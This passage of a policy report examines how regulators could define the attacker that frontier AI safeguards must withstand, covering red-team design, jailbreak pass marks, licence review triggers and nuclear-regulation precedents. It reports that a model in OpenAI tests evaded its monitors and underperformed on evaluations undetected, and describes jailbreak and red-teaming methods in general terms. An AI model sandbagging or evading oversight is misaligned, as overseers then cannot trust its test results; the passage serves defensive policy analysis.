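The regulator then doesn't have to decide which model is best, and the developer can start testing before release because it already has the model it needs. The capability gap in the formula is zero by design, so the result depends only on the safeguards. The standard rises only when the developer builds a better model, so competitors can't raise it.

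Panfilov and colleagues support part of this idea, since they want developers to measure how well each new model can attack other models before they release it. The EU's code of practice also reflects part of it by tying the choice of attacker to the developer's own models.

The option works badly for a developer whose models trail the frontier. If its model scores 0.62 in the worked example while attackers can already get one that scores 0.85, the test would show a 50% success rate, but real attackers would succeed 87% of the time. Every leading model ends up in the same position as it ages. A regulator can fix the problem for trailing developers by giving testers the stronger of the regulated model and the best other model that attackers can get, but new tests are still needed as models age.

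### Planning for the strongest state

The SL5 Task Force plans for attacks by the most capable states, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry eventually do something similar. Defining the adversary as such a state is the most durable of the fixed options. Safeguards that stopped it should also stop criminals, even if the criminals got a much better model, so a regulator would rarely need to change the rule.

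As Anthropic acknowledges, no developer can currently meet this standard. A regulator that made it a condition for a licence would have to refuse every application or, more likely, start granting exemptions. Testers couldn't check compliance properly either, because they can't hire attackers of that strength.

It also suits theft much better than jailbreaks. A state with its own advanced model gains relatively little by jailbreaking someone else's. Rescorla (2026) argues more broadly in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that developers can't practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because they can run open-weight models instead. US nuclear law likewise leaves defense against enemy states to the government.

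A regulator could still use this definition for a few defences of the weights that take years to build, such as isolated networks and secure buildings, because underestimating the attacker there would be very hard to correct. The definition is too strict to enforce as a general condition for releasing a model.

### Limiting the harm instead of describing the attacker

Aviation offers a precedent for a standard that doesn't specify an attacker. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI regulator could likewise set a limit on harm and let developers decide how to stay below it.

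The EU's code already asks developers to decide how much risk is acceptable and to add a safety margin for improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment and for people getting around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out this margin.

A limit on harm keeps its meaning however good attackers become. Take some invented figures:

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

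With 1,000 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success and $10 million of harm from each success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI tripled the number of attempts, a developer already at the limit on expected harm would have to cut the chance of success to a third of its previous level, without any amendment to the rule.

But estimating the numbers in a risk model still requires assumptions about the attacker, because the chance of success depends on who is trying and what tools they have. Ziosi and colleagues illustrate a cyber risk model with moderately resourced groups that use AI to attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which is effectively a definition of an attacker. They also cite researchers who have built nine models of cyber risk by breaking attacks into steps and estimating each one. Such models make their assumptions about the attacker visible but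 still depend on them.

The uncertainty is also large. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the expected harm in the example ranges from $1 million to $100 million, and the regulator can't tell whether the developer is complying. Ziosi and colleagues warn that records are sparse for rare, severe harms and that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision.

A limit on society's total losses is also hard to divide among developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* observes that an attacker whom one model refuses could try another. One developer's strong safeguards might therefore move an attack to a competitor's model without reducing the total harm. The limit doesn't determine whether the first developer should get credit in that case.

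Rescorla wants governments to focus on the later effects of misuse, for example by restricting the materials for chemical weapons and helping hospitals and open-source projects secure their software. This is sensible policy whatever definition a regulator chooses, but developers don't control most of it, so that part can't be a condition of their licences. A limit on harm is more useful for deciding how strong the reference adversary should be than as a substitute for one.

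### Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

The conclusion that no fixed definition can hold depends on three assumptions: that AI helps attackers at least as much as defenders, that attackers get new models quickly, and that nobody can build safeguards strong enough to stop everyone. If any of these is wrong, a fixed definition could last much longer.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gives a good reason to think AI favours attackers, reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He points out that an attacker knows at once whether an exploit has worked, and automated tools do well with such clear signals. Defenders often have no clear sign that they have succeeded. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to approve each step.

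The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, unlike attackers, critical sectors need reliable tools, but there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools for defence. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that cheap agents make it worthwhile to attack obscure or custom-built systems, which attackers used to ignore because each took so much manual work. The paper recommends that defenders build their own attacking agents to find out what attackers could do.

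The best evidence on the other side comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US companies in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to those without it. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite the extra work.

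Attackers don't seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures. Before the programme, they exploited about 1.4% of these companies' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. Most of the fall was in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the companies disclosed them.

Mosk's results aren't evidence that attacks became rarer, because the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell while the number they exploited didn't change. If companies disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%. If companies disclose 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share is 0.5%. The results are good evidence that defenders found many flaws attackers didn't know about, and did so without helping attackers.

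Some of the benefit spread to companies outside the programme. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had less to find in the participating companies' software. Those who had previously worked only on that software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

This has limited implications for a reference adversary because defenders had Mythos Preview for months before criminals had anything comparable. Mosk therefore measured the value of a head start, not what happens when both sides have the same model. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes.

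Britain's experience in 2026 was mixed. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Defenders may well have gained more than attackers during the summer and then lost some of that lead.

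But a reference adversary attacks a frontier developer, not an average company, and a frontier developer has better AI than nearly anyone else and has it earlier. The developer can search its own code with an unreleased model before outsiders can use it, and can test fixes on a copy of the network before applying them to live systems. Chismon's argument is therefore weaker for a frontier developer than for a hospital.

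Developers can use the same advantage against jailbreaks. OpenAI has used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and has improved its safeguards against them. It also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds don't work on new models, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. These checks keep old weaknesses from returning, but they do little to stop an attacker who invents a new jailbreak.

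The balance is different again for weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that, for a capability that could greatly increase the number of people able to do serious damage, there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Nobody can protect people exposed to a new disease within days, the way a software company can issue a patch.

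The first assumption is therefore doubtful for a well-run developer protecting its own network, but more plausible for biological misuse and for attacks on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the balance between attackers and defenders as something policy can change, through decisions about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. A regulator therefore has no firm basis for planning on permanent parity or a permanent advantage for either side.

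### Whether attackers get access soon

A fixed definition would soon go out of date, because at present attackers wait only about five months for an open-weight equivalent of each new model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, so an attacker with a fixed budget gets more attempts as well as a better model.

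Staged releases, better account checks and action against distillation could all make attackers wait longer for better models. But a definition based on today's best model would last five years only if that wait grew to nearly five years, far longer than it is now.

The choice between a fixed definition and one that moves matters less when licences are shorter. A fixed definition based on today's best closed model, without safeguards, might stay adequate throughout a six-month licence. But the regulator would have to rewrite it twice a year, so it would be fixed only for the length of each licence.

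### Whether anyone can build safeguards that stop everybody

If safeguards worked against all attackers, it wouldn't matter how a rule described the attackers. Panfilov and colleagues mention a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems become impossible to jailbreak, but note that it comes with no empirical evidence. The early Llama models did resist much stronger attackers, but the trade-off was that they refused some harmless requests.

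A more promising argument concerns software. Rescorla discusses a claim by Mozilla's Bobby Holley that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so AI tools should eventually be able to find them all. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. AI can also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of flaws. A team recently moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to such a language in less than two weeks.

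Rescorla thinks attackers will stay ahead in the short term. Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it, but most software teams will search for flaws with the same tools as everyone else. Software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use AI, which suggests that attackers would find many of the same flaws. People also can't carefully review large amounts of code newly written by AI.

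Even if Holley is right in the long run, the argument applies more to weight theft than to jailbreaks. A developer can keep its weights behind a small amount of software and check that software exhaustively. No such check is possible for a language model, because it can respond unpredictably to requests that nobody has tried, and Rescorla notes that nobody knows how to eliminate this risk.

Some defences, such as a slow link out of the network that holds the weights, work regardless of the attacker's skill. A fixed definition can remain adequate for these defences as long as the attacker can't get around them.

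The claim that no fixed definition can hold is therefore too broad. It seems right for jailbreaks and attacks on internet-facing software, at least while attackers get better models every few months, but seems wrong for physical access, the speed of a data link and the attacker's aims. The National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not fundamentally change their goals. A drafter can likewise fix the attacker's goals and update the tools that determine how fast and how often the attacker can try as models improve.

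### What an indexed definition costs

A developer needs to know what the law requires before it spends years and billions of dollars on a model. Under an indexed definition, it can't know exactly how strong the test attacker will be until shortly before the test. This loss of legal certainty is worst for anything slow to build.

Competitors would also gain some influence over the standard. If a company published a much better open-weight model a week before a rival's test, safeguards that would have passed before the release might fail. The company might even time the release to cause this. Since Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, their release schedules would partly determine what an American regulator demanded of American developers.

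Developers would also try to time their tests to their advantage. One that expected a strong model to be released in March would ask for a test in February. Two companies with identical safeguards could then get different results because they applied a month apart, which would be hard to defend in court.

However, a fixed definition offers less certainty than its wording suggests. If attackers using AI broke through safeguards that had passed a test against "four specialists", the developer and the regulator would have to argue about which tools the specialists were supposed to have. The developer might win, but it couldn't have known that when it applied for the licence.

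A regulator can keep indexing and reduce its drawbacks. It could publish the list of models 60 days before each test and ignore any released later. It could also use the same list for every developer tested in the same quarter, which would remove most of the advantage of applying early. The rest of the definition, including the number of people, the calendar time, the starting access and the required result, could stay the same for years. The US nuclear regulator divides its own definition in much the same way.

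Attackers won't observe the 60-day freeze, so a developer could pass in June against the April list while criminals were already using a model from May. The regulator would need separate procedures for retesting a licensed model when a model much better than those on the list appears.

A developer that fails because of a competitor's release will understandably feel that the rules changed unfairly. But its customers and the public face the attackers who exist after that release, even if its licence is based on an older model.

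## Testing safeguards against the attacker as defined

A regulator can specify which AI models the attacker has by publishing a list before each test. Somebody then has to play the attacker, with a set budget and deadline. The test also needs a pass mark that is set before the developer sees the results, because otherwise the developer could choose one that its safeguards already meet.

### Turning the definition into a test budget

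The corrected definition of the "small skilled team" described four security specialists with three months, $100,000, ordinary paid accounts and a list of AI models. At an assumed $100 an hour, four people working 40 hours a week for 13 weeks would earn $208,000, more than twice the team's budget. Real attackers don't usually pay themselves by the hour, so the test plan should state that the $100,000 covers only what the team buys, such as computing and accounts. The plan should also price computing at public rates, because a developer's own staff may get it almost free.

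A test with twelve people for one month takes the same total hours as one with four people for three months, but it leaves less time to wait out account bans and learn how the safeguards react.

The plan then gives the name and version of each AI model the team may use and states whether that model's own safeguards are on. It also sets a limit on computing or the number of attempts. The plan should specify access just as carefully, because a developer may offer the same model to different customers with different safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, recommends that developers report a separate result for each major way they offer a model.

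### Choosing the red team

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) recommend that a developer hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards as testers, and add members of the public through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Contractors would get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. The developer would drop those who do much worse than their colleagues, and no contractor could own shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the model passes.

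Clymer and colleagues also let testers use anything that real attackers could, including black markets and "other AI models". But writing jailbreaks by hand and directing AI agents are different skills, so a gifted tester who has never run an automated search might get less out of the computing budget than an ordinary programmer with good software. At least some of the team should therefore work mainly through AI.

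AI attackers are useful testers because a developer can run the same one against every version of a model, but they may not always try their hardest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, and it was able to underperform on evaluations without being detected. If an attacking model did this unprompted, the target's safeguards would look stronger than they are. To check for this, testers can first run the attacker against an older model with known weaknesses, although an attacker that held back only in important tests would pass.

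### Setting the pass mark

"The team finds no universal jailbreak" is a natural pass mark, but one team's failure is weak evidence. If such a team had an even chance of succeeding, half of all tests would still end in a pass. When *n* independent teams all fail, the highest chance of success that remains plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Teams, all of which fail | Each team's chance of success could still be as high as |
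|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

Few developers will hire thirty teams for three months each, so a test has to get more information from each tester. Clymer and colleagues record a curve for each red-team member showing how many of a set of harmful requests that person has fulfilled after a given number of hours. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Someone who has fulfilled 40% of the requests and is still improving is much more worrying than someone who has fulfilled none, even if neither has found a universal jailbreak. A pass mark can set limits on both the best jailbreak and the curves.

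It should also limit refusals of harmless requests, or a developer could pass by making the model refuse nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that measures the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Finally, the plan has to name who decides whether the model passed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

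### Running the test, fixing and retesting

Account bans complicate the test because testers who keep getting banned spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer leave the accounts open in the main test, tell testers when it would have banned them, and add a time penalty. A second red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

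This is practical, but the penalty could be much too large for an attacker who already holds fifty stolen accounts. A developer should therefore add at least one round with every safeguard switched on. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes such rounds, in which outside experts, working end to end, try to bypass all the company's defences.

When testers find a jailbreak, the developer needs to fix the underlying weakness, not just block the exact wording. Testers can check this by making several variations of the jailbreak and giving them to different colleagues. Clymer and colleagues also advise against training the safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the routine patching that also runs for real users. Otherwise the safeguards may become good at stopping only these testers.

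The retest should combine old jailbreaks with new attackers. Repeating old jailbreaks takes little effort and catches embarrassing failures. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new attackers should be people or AI models that haven't seen the fix.

The last step is to record the date, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the AI tools, hours and computing used, and the number of attempts. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, warns that organisations test against different sets of attacks without specifying them. This makes the results hard for others to reproduce and hard for the organisations to justify to auditors.

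### Whether published measures of effort survive AI assistance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally including the attackers considered and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
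3. Gather evidence that they work, using third parties to collect or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

A developer can follow these steps with any measure of effort, so the steps don't go out of date when attackers get better AI. A particular evaluation still can, depending mostly on the first and fourth steps. A developer who writes "a novice" at step one and reassesses once a year will be testing against the wrong attacker for much of that year.

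The safety case that Clymer and colleagues wrote with AISI staff is more specific, and so easier to fault. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. They argue that a hypothetical AI assistant with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The attackers they consider are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

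The developer first estimates how a novice's chance of success would grow with time if the assistant had no safeguards. It then adds the time that the red team needed to get past them:

chance of success after (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q*

Here *r* is the number of requests the novice has had answered, *Q* is how many a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent evading them. Experts also estimate how long novices will persist before giving up. If the safeguards make the attempt take longer than that, it fails.

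Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and, without safeguards, would make five a day and finish in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes four hours per request, that adds 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour days, for a total of 70 days. A novice who gives up after 30 days never finishes. If an AI agent searches for the jailbreaks instead and the novice spends only ten minutes on each request, the safeguards add about two days, and the novice finishes after about 22.

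The measure therefore works only if testers have the same AI tools as attackers and count the attacker's time separately from computing time. Clymer and colleagues allow the tools, but their curves show only hours, so a developer would also need to record the cost of computing. That cost matters at their chosen budget of $30,000. FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 at $14,000 or more, so we don't know whether $30,000 would be enough.

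The safety case deals better with attackers who improve after release. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working while the model is on sale, and the developer to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. They simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a fix within a month would be fast enough.

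Those three months depend on attacks being slow. In the simulation, novices need weeks or months of help, and the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack. Both assumptions are doubtful for cyber attacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over a test network in about five hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't yet handle fast attacks, or attacks that need only a few requests.

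Clymer and colleagues also relied on evidence that models couldn't fake good behaviour well enough to get through safety testing, as part of their case that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in real use. OpenAI's results for Astra make that inability harder to assume in 2026.

### What developers do now

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran its usual check that old jailbreaks no longer work and also attacked Astra with its "latest internal red-teaming attackers". The old jailbreaks represent a fixed attacker, while the internal AI attackers improve with OpenAI's technology. Only tests with the internal attackers can show whether better tools have made the safeguards easier to beat, so a regulator should ask for the two results separately.

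In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it aims to justify releases with safety cases. It would argue either that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous or, if it is, that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

Anthropic invites security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. In July 2026, as reported by Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the company also published a draft scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

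- **Capability gain**: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth**: how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization**: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Anthropic scores capability gain against the tools available at the time of the assessment. In its example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects the flaw. Any jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 overall.

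The scale is therefore an indexed definition already in use, at least in draft. Better AI tools lower its scores for capability gain as other models catch up, but raise its scores for how easy a jailbreak is to find and use, since that work once took specialists months. A company's open jailbreaks could drop to CJS-0 without the company fixing any of them. That is reasonable if the scale is meant to measure how much harm a jailbreak adds, but the drop isn't evidence that the safeguards work. A test record should count all successful jailbreaks, whatever their severity.

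OpenAI announced in September that it was working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, had proposed one by November. It resembles CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and grades a jailbreak's capability gain, scope and ease of use, which are close to three of Anthropic's four scores.

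Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers at FAR.AI but dispute the severity of their findings and set their own deadlines for fixes. A common rating scale would help by giving both sides the same terms, but it won't settle disputes if the developer still assigns the score.

### Who can test with the strongest tools

A developer can attack its own safeguards with unreleased models, which outside assessors often can't use. Even released models may be unavailable to them. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers would get GPT-6 Cyber at first. An assessor who isn't among them has to test with weaker tools than the developer has, and perhaps weaker than a state has.

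Independent researchers also face a legal problem. Gleave points out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

Two developers gave some assessors much closer access in the autumn of 2026. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

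An assessor embedded in a developer may still not be allowed to use the developer's best unreleased model as an attacker. A regulator who relies on an embedded assessor should explicitly ask for this access. If the developer refuses, its own staff could run the model while the assessor chooses the targets, watches the test and keeps the logs. This is weaker than independent testing, but better than having a strong assessor test with an old model.

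### How a test can mislead

A reader can spot most bad tests from the record, if the record is detailed enough:

| What went wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The red team used last year's model | The newest AI tool in the record is much older than the best one attackers could get on the test date |
| The benchmark has become too easy or too hard | Nearly every model gets the same score, close to 0% or 100% |
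| The test questions leaked | The model does much worse on new questions of similar difficulty |
| Testers tried each safeguard alone | The record has a result for every part but none for the whole system |
| An average hides a universal jailbreak | The success rate is low, but the record has no figure for the best single jailbreak |
| The developer picked the attacker | The attacker changes from one model to the next, or the developer compares the model only with its own earlier ones |

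The index from Artificial Analysis combines four public evaluations with common jailbreaking techniques. It suits customers comparing models on the same day, but developers can train on public questions, so a score that rises over the years may partly reflect familiarity with the questions. The testing company Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, and OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with newer flaws.

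Averages need the most care because they can hide an attack that works every time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons. That rate could mean that every attack works 1.4% of the time, or that 14 attacks in 1,000 work every time and the rest never do. The second case would be far more dangerous, because an attacker who found one of those 14 could keep using it. The average is still useful for ranking models, but a pass mark should depend on the most effective attack.

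Evaluators often test safeguards separately. The GovAI report found that most evaluations focus on safeguards built into the model and omit others, such as account checks and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" for judging the combined results of all these tests against different kinds of attackers.

A developer that picks its own attacker can get a flattering result without cheating. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* observes that developers have usually compared each model with the version before it. This comparison can show that a model has improved, but not that its safeguards are strong enough. The regulator or an outside assessor should choose the attacker and use the same one for competing models.

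### A test that passes in March and fails in September

The record below is invented. Testers attack one model with the team and budget set out at the start of this section. Each test uses a different team of four specialists with the same experience. The developer changes nothing between March and September. The model passes if no single jailbreak works on more than 75 of 100 harmful requests, a limit the regulator set in January.

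| | March | September | September, with March's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| Labour | 2,080 hours | 2,080 hours | 2,080 hours |
| Spending | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Attacking model, safeguards removed | Open-weight model A | Open-weight model B | Open-weight model A |
| Automated attempts | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Requests on which the best jailbreak works | 22 | 81 | 26 |
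| Result | Pass | Fail | Pass |

If the record had listed only the people, hours and money, the March and September test setups would look identical. The regulator might then suspect that the first team was lazy or that the developer had secretly weakened the safeguards. Because the record also lists the tools, the regulator can see that the change in tools is the most likely explanation. The third test supports this, since a new team with March's tools did about as well as the March team, even though it could look up anything others had published since. Luck could still explain some of the difference, because each test used only one team.

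Model B is more capable than model A and costs a fifth as much per attempt. The regulator can find out which difference matters by giving another team model B but only 200,000 attempts. If that team fails, the number of attempts was probably decisive, and the developer might pass the test again by closing accounts sooner after repeated refusals. If the team succeeds, the developer needs better classifiers or better refusal training, which will probably take longer.

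## Revising the definition and the licences that rest on it

In September, a licence based on a test in March still reflects what attackers could do in March. To deal with this, the regulator can review the definition on fixed dates, review it after certain events, or give every licence an end date.

The choice between reviewing a licence and giving it an end date matters most when the regulator is late. If a scheduled review is delayed, or nobody acts on an event that should trigger one, the licence stays in force and the public bears the risk. A licence with an end date lapses unless the developer passes a new test, so the developer has a strong reason to get the test done.

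End dates have drawbacks too. Companies that built their software on a model could lose access to the model because the regulator had a backlog, and the regulator would be tempted to grant extensions to avoid this. An end date also leaves a licence in force if attackers' tools suddenly improve halfway through it. A regulator could therefore use end dates for ordinary progress and triggers for jumps. At the lags measured in 2026, a test against the best closed model with its safeguards off stays current for about seven months, which suggests licences of about six months.

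### Which events should trigger a review

A good trigger gives the regulator time to act before criminals can use a new capability without safeguards. The estimates below use the access lags and release dates of 2026.

| Trigger | Likely warning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a better closed model | About five months | Releases are frequent, and many change little |
| A model solves a hard cyber range | One to three months, in the case of Zero Energy | Testing takes time, and somebody has to build the next range |
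| An open-weight model reaches a set score | None, or a few weeks if the developer announces the model before publishing its weights | Attackers get the model as soon as testers do |
| A real attack | None | Many attacks stay hidden |

The Zero Energy range shows how time spent on testing shortens the warning. AISI published GPT-6 Astra's success on 1 December, about three months after the model's release. By then, criminals could be only one to three months from having a comparable open-weight model. But AISI could tell a regulator the result privately much sooner.

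A trigger score gives the regulator even less time when the model is open-weight. Anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro when AISI published its results for the model. The regulator can gain time by setting the trigger score lower. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a trigger at half the worrying length gives about 4.7 months' warning, though it could be much shorter because progress is uneven.

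Real attacks come later than the other triggers for revision, but they are the hardest to dispute because they show that someone is both able and willing to attack. They are most useful for correcting a definition that turns out to be too weak.

New closed models give the most warning, but OpenAI alone released three between July and November. A regulator couldn't run a full review each time. It could instead run a short screening test in which the new model attacks a few licensed models under standard conditions. It would start a full review only if the model's success rate exceeded the previous best by a set margin. Requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities before release would give the regulator more time. About a month before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model.

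### How long the nuclear revision took

The attacks of September 2001 gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an obvious reason to revise its design basis threat, but the revision took more than five years.

The first security order listed in NRC (2009) imposed interim measures on 25 February 2002, five and a half months after the 11 September attacks. The commission revised its definition of the attacker in an order on 29 April 2003. Plant operators then had a year to submit new security plans and another six months to carry them out.

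These orders bound only existing plants. In August 2005 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to revise the regulation as well, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2006). The NRC proposed a rule that November and extended the comment period by 30 days because it overlapped with the holidays. The final rule took effect in April 2007. The NRC did not add other security requirements from the same period to its regulations until March 2009, and it gave existing plants until 31 March 2010 to comply.

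OpenAI's releases of July, September and November 2026 came about two months apart. At that pace, the nuclear steps would have lasted this long:

| Step | Time taken | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| From the attacks to the order revising the attacker | 20 months | 10 |
| From that order to the new security being in place | 18 months | 9 |
| From the proposed rule to the final rule taking effect | 17 months | 9 |
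| From the attacks to the final rule taking effect | 67 months | 33 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commission, because plants had to build barriers and hire guards, while an AI developer can change a classifier in days. Not every new model makes attackers much stronger, either. But the first two steps alone took over three years, and an AI regulator that took even a quarter as long would usually finish after criminals had the new model.

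The orders are the part worth copying because they let the commission strengthen security two and a half years before the final rule, then use what it had learned from them in writing that rule. An AI regulator would need a similar power to act first and complete the formal procedure later.

Regular reviews did much less to keep the definition current. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that the commission's staff had reviewed the threat twice a year, but the commission had revised the definition only twice since the late 1970s. It added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, and it made the 2003 changes after the attacks of 2001. Both revisions followed attacks or intrusions, which come without warning.

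In guidance from 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests less frequent reviews, one every 12 to 18 months, plus extra ones after an event, a change in law, a change at a facility or a request from an operator or technical body. That interval is sensible for guns and explosives, which change slowly, but a single AI developer could release six models in 12 months.

### Who decides how strong the attacker is

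GAO thought the commission's procedure began well. The threat staff screened each weapon or tactic by asking which groups had used it, how often, in what kind of country and against how well-guarded a target. They then showed a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected that some of the weapons were too expensive to defend against, or were typical of an enemy state and so the government's responsibility. The staff dropped some weapons from their recommendations and chose a smaller vehicle bomb than one they had considered.

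NRC officials told GAO that these changes were based on further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO didn't establish that this was false, but it criticised the NRC for having the same staff assess the threat and handle the industry's objections, which made it appear that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the threat assessment. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use, without explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably defeat.

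GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments and that the commission write down its criteria. Officials said they had already changed the procedure to better separate the two jobs, but they thought detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion. The commission again rejected such criteria in the 2007 rule, calling them "unduly restrictive".

The IAEA is more open about cost. Its guidance lets a state weigh the cost of security against the benefit to society, but only after analysts have described the credible attackers. Analysts also shouldn't leave out an attacker just because existing defences would stop them, since an operator might later remove those defences.

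An AI regulator could follow the same order. A technical body such as AISI or its US counterpart, CAISI, would publish what attackers can do. The regulator would then hear from developers, decide which attackers their safeguards must withstand, and give a reason for each one it left out. If developers couldn't afford to stop an attacker, the public would at least learn that the attacker existed and that developers weren't required to plan for them.

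The difficulty is that developers often have the best information about future attackers. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, so nobody outside the companies and the government can tell how soon attackers might make the same discoveries.

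Secrecy is reasonable here, but it gives the regulated companies some influence over the definition. A developer could overstate a danger to burden its competitors, or understate one to protect its own licence. The regulator should therefore have the right to test unreleased models itself, and should state how confident it is in information that comes only from developers. The IAEA similarly asks intelligence agencies to rate their confidence in the information they supply.

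### End dates in cryptography

Cryptographers have long planned for attackers who get stronger every year. RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing data, relies on a large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can break the key. Longer numbers take more work to factor, so standards bodies forecast how much computing power attackers will have and retire each key length before it becomes unsafe.

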